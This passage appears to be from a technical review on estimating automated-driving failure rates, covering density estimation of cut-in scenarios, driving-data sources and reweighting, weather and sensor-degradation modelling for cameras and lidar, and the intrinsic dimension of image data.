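*Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) tests both methods on 2,916 cut-ins from highD. It describes each cut-in by the two vehicles' speeds, the distance between them and the other vehicle's sideways speed. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. The flow generally gave held-out cut-ins a higher likelihood than kernel density estimation (KDE) did. For the most extreme cut-ins, KDE did better with 40% of the data or less, and the two were about equal with more.

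In simulations of a driver model on scenarios from each distribution, KDE gave a collision probability roughly 40 times higher. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and held-out likelihood cannot settle it because the collisions lie in the tails, where there is hardly any data. Both estimates fell as the amount of data grew. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) had already explained why this happens with KDE. Less data leads to a wider bandwidth, which puts more probability in the tails.

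Repeating the calculation does not show this uncertainty either. With the full dataset, 50 repetitions gave almost identical KDE results because fitting a KDE to the same data always produces the same density. A reviewer should ask for the collision probability under at least two density models, as well as under resampled data.

### Whether there is enough data

De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) offer a way to judge whether a dataset is large enough in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*. They estimate the mean integrated squared error, the squared difference between the true and estimated densities, added up over all parameter values and averaged over possible datasets. Since the true density is unknown, they substitute the KDE into a standard approximation of the error. On artificial data with a known density, the approximation followed the true error but was consistently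 somewhat too high.

They then applied it to about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving by 20 people, leaving out full stops. Each event had three parameters: average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. When all three were treated as dependent, the error fell as $0.019\,n^{-0.18}$, where $n$ is the number of events. When deceleration was treated as independent of the other two, it fell as $0.017\,n^{-0.26}$. Reaching an error of 0.003 would take about 800 events with the independence assumption and about 28,000 without it.

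The saving is real only if deceleration is independent of the other parameters. Deceleration was fairly weakly correlated with them, but the error measure does not include the error from wrongly assuming independence. An engineer could therefore meet the target sooner just by choosing a worse model.

Based on experience with these data, de Gelder and colleagues suggest an error of 0.01 for ordinary driving and about 0.001 for edge cases. Extending their fitted curves suggests that reaching 0.001 would require about 50,000 braking events with the independence assumption and on the order of ten million without it. At the recorded rate of 47 events per hour, that is roughly 1,100 hours of driving with the assumption and more than 200,000 without it. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, so they indicate only the scale of the problem. Other methods are needed for kinds of events that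 don't appear in the recordings.

### Where the recordings come from

Instrumented-vehicle studies give detailed data on a known group of drivers. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes a Michigan study with 16 cars and 108 volunteers, and a later programme with more than 2,800 vehicles. Volunteers may drive more carefully than other people, especially when they know the car is recording them. A prescribed route adds another bias, because 20 drivers on one route provide 20 samples of driving behaviour but only one of roads.

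The driver affects exposure too. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that de Gelder's exposure figures came from experienced human drivers on such a route, and argues that exposure depends on the automated system. A system that keeps a longer distance to the vehicle ahead leaves more room for others to cut in. Its developers can use human driving for a first estimate, but they need to measure the rate again once the system is driving.

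A drone records every vehicle on a stretch of road, and each can be treated in turn as the car that another vehicle cuts in front of. This yields many events quickly, and drivers do not know they are being filmed. The distance used to calculate the cut-in rate has to include the distance travelled by every vehicle, so 200 vehicles filmed over 400 metres contribute 80 km. However, the footage covers only a few places, follows each driver for only seconds, and includes no images from a vehicle's own camera.

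Fleet logs cover far more driving, though *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that existing fleets usually carry an earlier generation of sensors. Their data can help model the scenarios but cannot predict how a new sensor will perform in them. To predict that, the framework requires a smaller fleet with the latest sensors, plus test-track experiments for rare, high-risk situations.

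Public fleet data also tend to lack a usable denominator, such as distance driven, for calculating rates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from US government reports, which do not give the distance driven. It takes the distance from Waymo's announcements, which report 170.7 million miles across four metropolitan areas up to December 2025. It excludes crashes in other cities because they lack reliable mileage data. The resulting crash rate does not measure how often cut-ins occur, because a crash also depends on how the car responded.

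Waymo's public motion dataset records cut-ins in short clips. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) starts with 104,000 clips of 9.1 seconds each and keeps 25,906, about 65 hours in total, in which the automated car sustains at least 5 m/s for five seconds. Dividing the number of cut-ins by 65 hours would give a valid rate only if the clips were a random sample of driving, and even then the speed filter would have removed stop-and-go traffic. The data are better suited to the study's purpose, comparing how drivers cut in ahead of automated and human-driven vehicles.

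Event-triggered recording causes a more severe version of this problem. For example, a fleet might experience 10,000 cut-ins, 500 of them with a short gap, and save a clip only when the driver brakes hard. If that happens in 200 cut-ins, half of them with a short gap, then short gaps make up 50% of the clips but only 5% of actual cut-ins. The other 400 short-gap cut-ins are not recorded. The developer also cannot assume that an automated system would have braked hard in the same 200 cases. A fleet can avoid this sampling bias by also saving clips at random times.

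### Reweighting to known traffic totals

If a fleet drives in the wrong mix of conditions but engineers know the right one, for instance from traffic counts, they can weight the recordings by condition, just as for the balanced test set. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of equally weighted recordings that would give the same precision.

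Suppose a fleet records 900 hours on motorways, with 5 cut-ins per hour, and 100 hours in cities, with 1 per hour. The raw rate is 4.6 cut-ins per hour. In operation, however, vehicles will spend 30% of their time on motorways and 70% in cities. Weighting each motorway hour by 0.3/0.9, or one third, and each city hour by 0.7/0.1, or 7, gives a corrected rate of 2.2 per hour.

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,000, or 200 hours, a fifth of the recorded time. This formula is exact for Poisson events that are equally common on both kinds of road. Cut-ins are rarer in the city, so the heavily weighted city hours add less noise, and the effective sample size for cut-ins is about 400 hours. It would be less than 200 hours for a scenario found mainly in cities, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars.

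Capping the large weights recovers some precision but brings back some of the bias. Limiting the city weight to 3 raises the effective sample size to 360 hours but also raises the estimated rate to 3.0.

The units have to match here too, because traffic statistics often count vehicle-kilometres rather than hours. At 100 km/h on motorways and 25 km/h in cities, spending 30% of driving hours on motorways means covering 63% of the kilometres there. Using 63% as the share of hours would give 3.5 cut-ins per hour.

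Weighting recordings by road type does not correct for cautious drivers, missed detections or a poor choice of city streets. If the fleet never drove on rural roads, engineers have to collect recordings there or leave those roads out of the claim.

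## Adding weather, lighting and sensor degradation

Weather and light affect a failure rate by changing how often a vehicle encounters each situation and what its sensors record when it does. Weather records can help estimate the frequencies, $P(c)$ and $p(\theta \mid c)$ in the formula for the input distribution, but they contain no images, so the distribution of images, $p(x \mid \theta, c)$, has to come from real recordings or a model of the sensor.

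### Matching weather to driving

To estimate the frequencies, an engineer joins two tables. The first lists where and when the vehicles drive, divided into stretches of perhaps five minutes. The second gives the weather at each place and time, from stations, radar or a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather made by applying one method to a whole archive of observations). For each stretch, the engineer looks up the rain rate and visibility, calculates the sun's position, and adds its duration to the total for that combination of conditions.

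The sun's height $h$ depends only on place and time:

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi \sin\delta + \cos\varphi \cos\delta \cos H,$$

where $\varphi$ is the latitude, $\delta$ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and $H$ is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon. At 52° north, the noon sun stands 14.6° above the horizon on the shortest day, low enough to shine into the forward camera of a southbound vehicle. At midsummer it reaches 61.4°, far above the picture. *IUPUI Driving Videos and Images in All Weather and Illumination Conditions* (2021) notes that the sun is often in view on sunny days when the vehicle drives south. An engineer therefore needs the vehicle's heading and the cloud cover as well as the time.

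Climate statistics for a city would be enough only if vehicles drove equally often at all hours of the year. In a hypothetical city, it rains for 16% of the hours in the winter half of the year and 4% in the summer half. Nights last 16 hours in winter and eight in summer, and within each season rain is equally likely at any hour.

| Hours of use | Dark | Rain | Product of the two | Dark and raining |
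|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours of the year | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 08:00–16:00 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 16:00–24:00 | 75% | 10% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 16:00–24:00, with 60% of the driving in winter | 80% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Multiplying the separate shares of dark hours and wet hours underestimates the share that are both, because darkness and rain both peak in winter. The joint model should also include traffic. If a dark, wet hour has 70% as many pedestrians as other hours, the 9.0% of hours in the third row account for only 6.5% of pedestrians. Weather also changes how people drive, so scenario parameters estimated in dry weather may not hold in rain.

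Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019), in *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, did most of this matching for the continental United States. They took 125,012 fatal crashes from 2006 to 2011, leaving out those in which police noted alcohol or drugs, and looked up the precipitation in a radar reanalysis with 0.01° cells and a reading every five minutes. Rain or snow was falling at 7.7% of the crashes. They then calculated that it fell 5.8% of the time at the same places, hours and times of year between 2000 and 2011. An engineer can reuse that second calculation by replacing the crashes with a fleet's trips.

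Stevens and colleagues had no traffic volumes, so the 5.8% is still the frequency of precipitation where and when people drive, rather than the share of driving done in precipitation. If precipitation reduced traffic by a tenth, about 5.3% of driving would happen in it, and it would raise the risk per kilometre by more than the 34% they report. They also left out the sun's position, which the hour and month capture only roughly.

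Radar can detect small showers that weather stations miss. In one case, radar showed rain at the site of a crash while the nearest hourly station, several kilometres away, recorded none all day. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) assigns each road segment to one of 27 weather stations and converts the readings into a weight for the route planner. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 across the stations on an ordinary day and from 0.14 to 0.58 on a day of thunderstorms, so the choice of station matters most in severe weather. Radar coverage also has gaps, especially in mountains and in the western United States, where antennas are far apart.

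Coarse weather data can be good enough for some purposes. *Estimating Wet-Pavement Exposure with Precipitation Data* (Wang, Veneziano and colleagues, 2008) updated the table of wet time by county that California uses to find roads with too many wet-weather crashes. The study interpolated between rain stations and averaged over each county, then tried separate values for quarter-mile sections of a few highways. The finer values made no significant difference to the list of suspect sites. However, the list can stay the same while the wet-time percentages change, and a failure rate depends on those percentages.

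Vehicles can also record the weather themselves. *The impacts of heavy rain on speed and headway Behaviors* (Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh, 2018) identified rainy trips in a large naturalistic driving study by checking whether the wipers were on. Wipers respond to conditions at the vehicle, but they also run in spray from lorries and do not measure how hard it is raining. *Impact of Rain Intensity on Interstate Traffic Speeds Using Connected Vehicle Data* (Sakhare, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) matched 275,422 trip records to high-resolution weather data. These records come from 42 rainy days, which suits a study of speed, but the share of rain in them would greatly overstate its share of a year's driving.

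The frequency of each condition should be given as a range, whatever the source. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, calls for an upper and a lower bound and suggests weather bureaus as one source. If rain accounts for 8–12% of driving and fog for 1–3%, with no overlap, then 85–91% of driving has neither.

### Fog in a camera image

Fog is the easiest kind of weather to model because one number describes its density. Light from an object at distance $d$ reaches the camera with transmission

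$$t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $\beta$ is the attenuation coefficient. Meteorologists report fog as a meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance at which transmission falls to 5%. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, $\beta$ is about 3/MOR. An MOR of 100 metres gives a $\beta$ of 0.03 per metre, and at 50 metres the transmission is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%.

The lost light gives way to a grey veil. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the standard equation for each pixel,

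$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t),$$

where $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $I$ is the brightness in fog, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself. A pedestrian's dark coat with a brightness of 0.2 in front of a wall at 0.6 has a contrast of 0.4. With $A$ at 0.85 and both at 50 metres, the coat becomes 0.70 and the wall 0.79. The veil adds the same amount to both, so the difference shrinks to 22% of 0.4, or 0.09. At 100 metres it would be 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

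Each input to this equation can be wrong. Mohamed and Huang estimate distances from the photograph with a neural network whose average relative error was 15% on a standard driving dataset. An object at 50 metres that the network places at 57.5 metres gets a transmission of 18%, as if the MOR were 87 metres. They also measured $A$ in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images. It averaged about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.85 in the other, so fog brightness is another scenario parameter with its own distribution. The equation also assumes uniform fog under diffuse light, which fails at night when headlamps light the fog directly ahead.

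The equation also introduces an error in the noise, because it multiplies everything in $J$ by the transmission, including the noise in the original photograph. In a real camera, the noise arises after the light has passed through the fog. Unless the simulation adds noise back, the distant parts of a synthetic fog image are less noisy than those of a real one, and faint objects there are easier to detect.

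### Noise, exposure, blur and dirt

A simulation should also apply the other effects in the order in which they occur. Light passes through the air and then through the lens and any dirt and droplets on it. The sensor collects the light during the exposure, adds noise, and passes the result to software that sharpens and compresses the image.

In low light, much of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%. With 100 photons it varies by 10, or 10%. A longer exposure reduces this noise but adds motion blur of roughly

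$$b = \frac{f\,v\,T}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $v$ is the object's sideways speed relative to the camera, $T$ is the exposure time and $d$ is the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s 20 metres ahead smears over 0.75 pixels in a hundredth of a second and 2.5 pixels in a thirtieth. Noise and blur are therefore dependent, and the camera's exposure settings determine the balance between them. If the camera logs exposure time and gain (amplification) with every frame, a few weeks of logs give their joint distribution directly.

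Dirt on the lens is harder to model because it depends on what happened earlier. *Brno Urban Dataset* (2021) describes a winter drive in which freezing rain almost completely blinded every camera within several minutes. Its table of recordings lists the weather on that drive as "soft rain", so the worst images can't be identified from the label. *RADIATE* (2020), a radar dataset, reports that heavy snowfall can block the sensors within three minutes. A weather archive can provide the hours of snow, but only maintenance records or the vehicles' own logs show how long a lens stays dirty. A blockage that starts once in 50 hours of driving and lasts 15 minutes affects 0.5% of driving time.

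### Rain and fog in lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, so the light crosses the fog twice. With an MOR of 100 metres, the return from an object 50 metres away has $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of its strength in clear air, while the camera keeps 22% of the contrast. Fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse. The simulation method that Mohamed and Huang adopt compares the weakened return from the object with the strongest return from the fog. If the fog's return is stronger, the point moves to a false position closer to the sensor, so distant objects can disappear from the data. Otherwise the point stays in place with reduced intensity.

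Simulators do not always include these effects. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), bad weather in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, mainly affects the camera and leaves lidar and radar idealised. The paper adds a scattering model for lidar and leaves radar unchanged because earlier studies found that fog and rain hardly affect it. Without such an addition, simulated fog would not degrade the lidar, and the measured failure rate of a system that combines camera and lidar would be too low. Lidar also has flaws in clear weather, and *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) lists range noise, missing returns, multiple reflections and points that mix two surfaces.

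### Four sources of bad-weather images

Engineers can record real weather, simulate its physics, distort clear images with simple filters, or train a network to translate clear images into bad-weather ones.

| Source | Link to measured weather | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | Only if someone measured the weather at the time | Few storms and few places |
| Physical simulation | Direct, through MOR or rain rate | Omits effects that nobody modelled |
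| Synthetic corruptions | None until someone calibrates the severity levels | Crude imitations of weather |
| Learned translation | Indirect, through the training images | Can alter or invent objects |

Real recordings are the reference for the other three, but few exist. *RADIATE* contains 18 minutes of substantial rain and 34 minutes of snow. Its team recorded fog whenever they happened to encounter it, sometimes while parked. *K-Radar* (2022) defines fog as weather in which distant objects are "dimly visible", which cannot be matched to a visibility record. It defines day as roughly 06:00 to 16:00 and night as 20:00 to 04:00, leaving out most twilight. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) points out that existing lidar datasets do not pair the same scenes across sensors or weather. A difference between clear and rainy recordings can therefore come from the streets as well as the rain.

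Translation networks can learn effects that are hard to write as formulas, and some recent versions add physical models. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this combination to simulate rain and snow. It reports that the simulated data closely match real data on four statistical measures and that training on them improves object detection. A detector could still miss more or fewer pedestrians in the simulated scans than in real ones, because losing a few points on a distant person barely changes the statistics of a whole scan.

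### Comparisons of real and simulated weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones. They used semantic segmentation networks trained on clear images from the Cityscapes dataset to assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They ran each network on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions. For each kind of corruption, they calculated the correlation between the networks' real and synthetic scores.

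| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. That is fair for choosing between networks, at least on average, but a correlation doesn't measure the level of performance. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would be unchanged. Oddly, a frost overlay also predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Perhaps the correlations partly reflect that strong networks do well on most distortions, whatever they look like.

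Mohamed and Huang tested whether simulating fog with more accurate physics improves object detectors. They added fog to 270,000 clear images, trained detectors on them, and then continued training on real fog. They had only 1,140 real fog images to divide between training, validation and testing. At the default learning rate, detectors trained first on synthetic fog did worse than one trained on real fog alone. A learning rate ten times higher let the network move further from what it had learned in synthetic fog, and it then beat the real-only detector by up to 0.0117 in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning used a single random seed, so such a small gain is uncertain. People preferred these fog images to those from an older method in 93% of 440 comparisons, but this doesn't measure how closely either simulation matches real fog.

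Simulation can also get the joint distribution wrong. Mohamed and Huang note that real fog usually means fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets, but their foggy images keep the traffic of a clear day. The images also keep their original labels. With an MOR of 50 metres, an object 100 metres away retains 0.25% of its contrast, so a test on such images would count misses that no camera could avoid.

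Test tracks can use real water and real sensors, but their artificial rain can still differ from natural rain. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from CARISSMA, a German test facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In their own experiment, they set the equipment to "drizzle" and measured the rainfall rate, drop sizes and fall speeds at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area. They compared the results with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China.

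The two best paths through this "drizzle" corresponded to natural rain of 8.3 and 11.5 mm/h, which Stevens and colleagues would class as heavy. The artificial rain also had too many small, slow drops. Their realism scores, based on a similarity measure that equals 1 for a perfect match, were only 0.46 and 0.43 for the two paths. An engineer who combined test results at this setting with the frequency of natural drizzle would give far too much weight to the effects of heavy rain.

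### From a benchmark score to a failure rate

Corruption benchmarks usually apply each distortion at several severity levels and average the results. Their designers choose the levels to give a useful range of difficulty. Agnihotri and colleagues used level 3 of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Neither the levels nor the average indicates how often a vehicle encounters such images.

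To turn the scores into a failure rate, the engineer converts each level into a physical quantity, estimates how often each range of that quantity occurs during use, and weights the results by those frequencies. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), for example, varies CARLA's fog from 5% to 100% of its maximum, a scale with no counterpart in weather records. An engineer could convert a fog setting by placing a black-and-white target at several distances, measuring its contrast, and fitting $\beta$. If 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, that setting corresponds to an MOR of 100 metres.

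The next table uses Mohamed and Huang's five fog levels, but its miss rates and frequencies are invented. Each level covers a range of similar visibilities.

| MOR | Miss rate | Share of all objects | Contribution to overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.5% | 0.60% | 0.0030% |
| 200 m | 1% | 0.20% | 0.0020% |
| 150 m | 2% | 0.10% | 0.0020% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.07% | 0.0035% |
| 50 m | 20% | 0.03% | 0.0060% |
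| Total | | 1.00% | 0.0165% |

The unweighted average of the five miss rates is 5.7%, but the miss rate in fog is 1.65% because most fog is light. Fog adds 0.0165 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The densest fog contains 3% of the foggy objects but causes 36% of the misses in fog. If it contained 6% of them instead, with the lightest fog's share reduced to match, the miss rate in fog would rise to about 2.2%.

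Transmission does not change in proportion to visibility, so visibility has to be divided into bands before averaging. Over a distance of 50 metres, an even mixture of fog with MORs of 50 and 300 metres has an average transmission of 33%, while uniform fog with the average MOR of 175 metres would have a transmission of 42%.

Some corruptions cannot be assigned a realistic frequency. Noise and blur can be matched to exposure logs, but "elastic" distortion, which warps the image as if it were on rubber, corresponds to nothing in ordinary driving. Testing with it may still expose a weakness, but the results should have no weight in the failure rate.

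### Signs of a wrong sensor model

In a model of uniform fog, the logarithm of image contrast should fall linearly with distance, with slope $-\beta$. The logarithm of the lidar return, corrected for its normal weakening with distance, should fall twice as steeply. If the camera and lidar models imply different values of $\beta$ for the same fog, at least one is wrong. Performance that improves as the weather gets worse is another warning sign. Xia and colleagues describe an artificial-rain experiment in which the number of lidar points on a target fell at medium to high rain rates but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles, drop sizes and spray pattern.

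Xia and colleagues also compare sensor readings with a range from real rain of the same intensity, using 728 recordings of a dummy at a fixed distance. For a reading $y$ and a real range from $L$ to $U$, they calculate

$$D = \frac{\max(0,\; L - y,\; y - U)}{U - L}.$$

If real rain leaves 180 to 220 lidar points on the dummy and artificial rain leaves 240, $D$ is 20/40, or 0.5. The method uses $D$ to widen the uncertainty around the equivalent rain rate. For estimating a failure rate, it would be better to keep the direction of the error too, since 240 points means the artificial rain degrades the lidar data too little. The natural rain reached only 20 mm/h, so the method cannot yet be used to check a simulated cloudburst.

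The most direct check is to run the detector on real and simulated images with the same measured weather and similar objects, and compare the miss rates. Suppose it misses 2% of the simulated objects and 3 of 60 real ones. The exact 95% interval for the real miss rate is 1.0% to 13.9%, so the simulation could be right or badly wrong. With 30 misses among 600 real objects, the interval is 3.4% to 7.1%, and the simulation is clearly too optimistic. This calculation treats the objects as independent. If all 600 came from one storm, the engineer would need recordings from other storms before trusting the interval.

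## How much image data a density estimate needs

To correct a test set's mix within a condition, an engineer would need to estimate a density over images. The amount of data this takes depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Kernel density estimation (KDE) has a simple error formula that shows why.

### Bias, variance and bandwidth

KDE estimates the density at a point $x$ by taking a weighted average over a neighbourhood of width $h$, the bandwidth. If $x$ is at a peak, its surroundings are less dense, so the average is too low. This error is called bias. If the density is twice differentiable and the kernel, which sets the weights, is symmetric, the slope has no effect because the excess on one side cancels the shortfall on the other. The remaining bias comes from the curvature and is about $a h^2$, where $a$ does not depend on $h$.

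The variance depends on how many data points the bump covers. That number is proportional to $n h^d$, for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, so the variance is about $b/(n h^d)$. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$\text{MSE} \approx a^2 h^4 + \frac{b}{n h^d}.$$

A wider bump raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $h^{4+d} = d\,b/(4a^2 n)$, so the best bandwidth shrinks as $n^{-1/(4+d)}$. With that bandwidth, both terms fall as $n^{-4/(4+d)}$.

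Ignoring the constants, an error of 0.1 requires $10^{(4+d)/4}$ samples.

| Dimensions | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 2.8 times |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8 times |
| 40 | $10^{11}$ | 2,048 times |
| 4,096 (a grey image of 64 × 64 pixels) | $10^{1025}$ | Over $10^{308}$ times |

These numbers show how the requirement scales, not how many images a real project needs. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the unknown density, and how much an error of 0.1 matters depends on the units. With real data, the error may also not fall at the rate the exponent gives. For de Gelder and colleagues' braking events, which have three dependent parameters, the estimated error fell much more slowly than the formula's $n^{-0.57}$.

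The requirement grows so fast because neighbourhoods in many dimensions are almost empty. If data points fill a cube evenly, a cube inside it with half the side length contains 25% of them in two dimensions, 0.4% in eight, and about one in a trillion in 40.

Rare images need even more data. The constant $b$ is proportional to the density at $x$, so the variance divided by the squared density is proportional to $1/(n h^d p(x))$. At the same bandwidth, an image with a hundredth of another's density needs a hundred times as much data for the same relative precision. The accuracy of the weights $p/q$ that correct a test set depends on this relative precision.

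### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Images occupy pixel space unevenly. If a fixed camera films a scene in which only the brightness of a lamp and the position of a pedestrian on a path can change, its images lie on a curved two-dimensional surface, or manifold, however many pixels they have. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data vary locally, which here is two.

A common way to estimate it is the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004. As *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) explains, it relies on the number of data points within a small ball growing as the radius to the power of the intrinsic dimension $m$. The calculation has five steps:

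1. Choose an image $x$ and measure the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the dataset.
2. Assume that the density is constant within this neighbourhood.
3. Model the neighbours as a Poisson process. Given $T_k$, each closer neighbour lies within distance $t$ with probability $(t/T_k)^m$, so $\log(T_k/T_j)$ has an average of $1/m$.
4. Average these logarithms and invert the result:

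$$\hat m(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

5. Repeat for many images, average the values of $1/\hat m(x)$, and invert again.

Neighbours at distances of 5, 8, 9 and 10 give an estimated dimension of 2.9, while neighbours at 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10 give 17. The second estimate is higher because, in many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the neighbours are all almost equally far away.

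Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to standard image collections, with $k$ between 3 and 20. They estimated 7–13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13–26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 26–43 for ImageNet, whose images contain 150,528 values each. The ImageNet estimate was only 15–22 for pairs of classes at 32 by 32 pixels, so an engineer can't assume a published figure applies to another camera.

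To check the method, they used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. Setting some of these inputs to zero limits the intrinsic dimension to at most the number left free. With ten free inputs, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs settled around 10. An appendix gives results for other numbers of free inputs, each from 10,000 images.

| Free inputs | Estimate with $k = 3$ | Estimate with $k = 20$ |
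|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

The estimator could not distinguish 64 free inputs from 128. This alone doesn't prove that it underestimates dimension, because the number of free inputs is only a maximum for the intrinsic dimension, and BigGAN may not use them all. Pope and colleagues found stronger evidence when they added 256-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10. The noise guarantees an intrinsic dimension of at least 256, but the estimate with $k = 5$ was 28. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, it was 197. They had expected low estimates here and suggest that the likely cause is a shortage of images.

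### Evidence that the estimates are too low

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested the estimator on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension. The shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension increased, probably because with so few points in so many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the density is no longer constant across the neighbourhood.

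Schulte and Rügamer show that estimates of intrinsic dimension can be unreliable even for comparisons, although researchers often treat them as lower bounds that are good enough for that purpose. Standard neural network layers cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of their input, yet estimates typically rise over the early layers. An engineer who compares the estimated dimensions of images and their latent codes could therefore be wrong about which is higher.

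Diffusion models offer another way to measure intrinsic dimension. These networks learn to remove noise from images, and when an image has very little noise, the correction points straight back towards the surface on which clean images lie. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) add slight noise to an image many times and collect the corrections. The corrections almost vanish in directions that run along the surface, so counting those directions gives the dimension. They compared the two methods on MNIST and on artificial images of squares and blurred blobs, whose dimension they controlled.

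| Images | True dimension | Nearest-neighbour MLE | Diffusion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 10 | 8.2–8.5 | 11 |
| Squares | 20 | 14.4–15.0 | 22 |
| Squares | 100 | 34.4–37.7 | 100 |
| Blobs | 100 | 35.3–39.7 | 98 |
| MNIST | Unknown | 13.3–14.1 | 152 |

Stanczuk and colleagues' value of 152 for MNIST is the highest among the images they tested. To check it, they trained networks to compress the digits into codes of different lengths and reconstruct them. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at the lengths given by the MLE and levelled off near 152, so they urge caution about Pope and colleagues' figures.

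That seems right, although 152 is also uncertain. In the same comparison, two methods based on principal component analysis gave 38 and 706 for MNIST. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for these estimators, also reports wide disagreement on MNIST and finds that some methods give inaccurate estimates when data vary much more in some directions than in others. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks the nearest-neighbour MLE in its bottom tier.

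### Density on a surface

If data lie on a low-dimensional surface, a density estimate in theory needs much less data. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports results in which the amount of data KDE needs grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels. Similar results exist for data concentrated near a surface.

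The saving comes from the variance term. On a surface of $m$ dimensions, a bump of width $h$ covers a number of data points proportional to $n h^m$, regardless of the number of pixels. Dividing by $h^m$ instead of $h^d$ gives a density per unit of surface. For a smooth density on a gently curved surface, the earlier derivation works with $m$ in place of $d$, and the error falls as $n^{-4/(4+m)}$.

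However, a density per unit of surface is not a density over pixels, and data lying exactly on the surface has no ordinary pixel density. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues illustrate this with a curve in a plane. The curve has no area, so integrating any density in the plane over it gives zero instead of one. Spreading the probability over a thin strip around the curve gives a valid density, but halving the strip's width doubles that density, which grows without limit as the strip narrows. For a 40-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 pixels, halving the width in the other 4,056 directions multiplies the density by about $10^{1221}$, so the result depends almost entirely on the chosen width.

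Real camera images lie near a surface at best, because sensor noise changes every pixel separately. At a fine enough scale, the images vary in as many directions as there are pixels. They therefore have a density over pixel values, but it largely reflects the noise. An engineer can instead estimate the density of scenes by using a bandwidth much wider than the noise, but this ignores differences in noise that might determine whether the detector fails.

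### Local dependence between pixels

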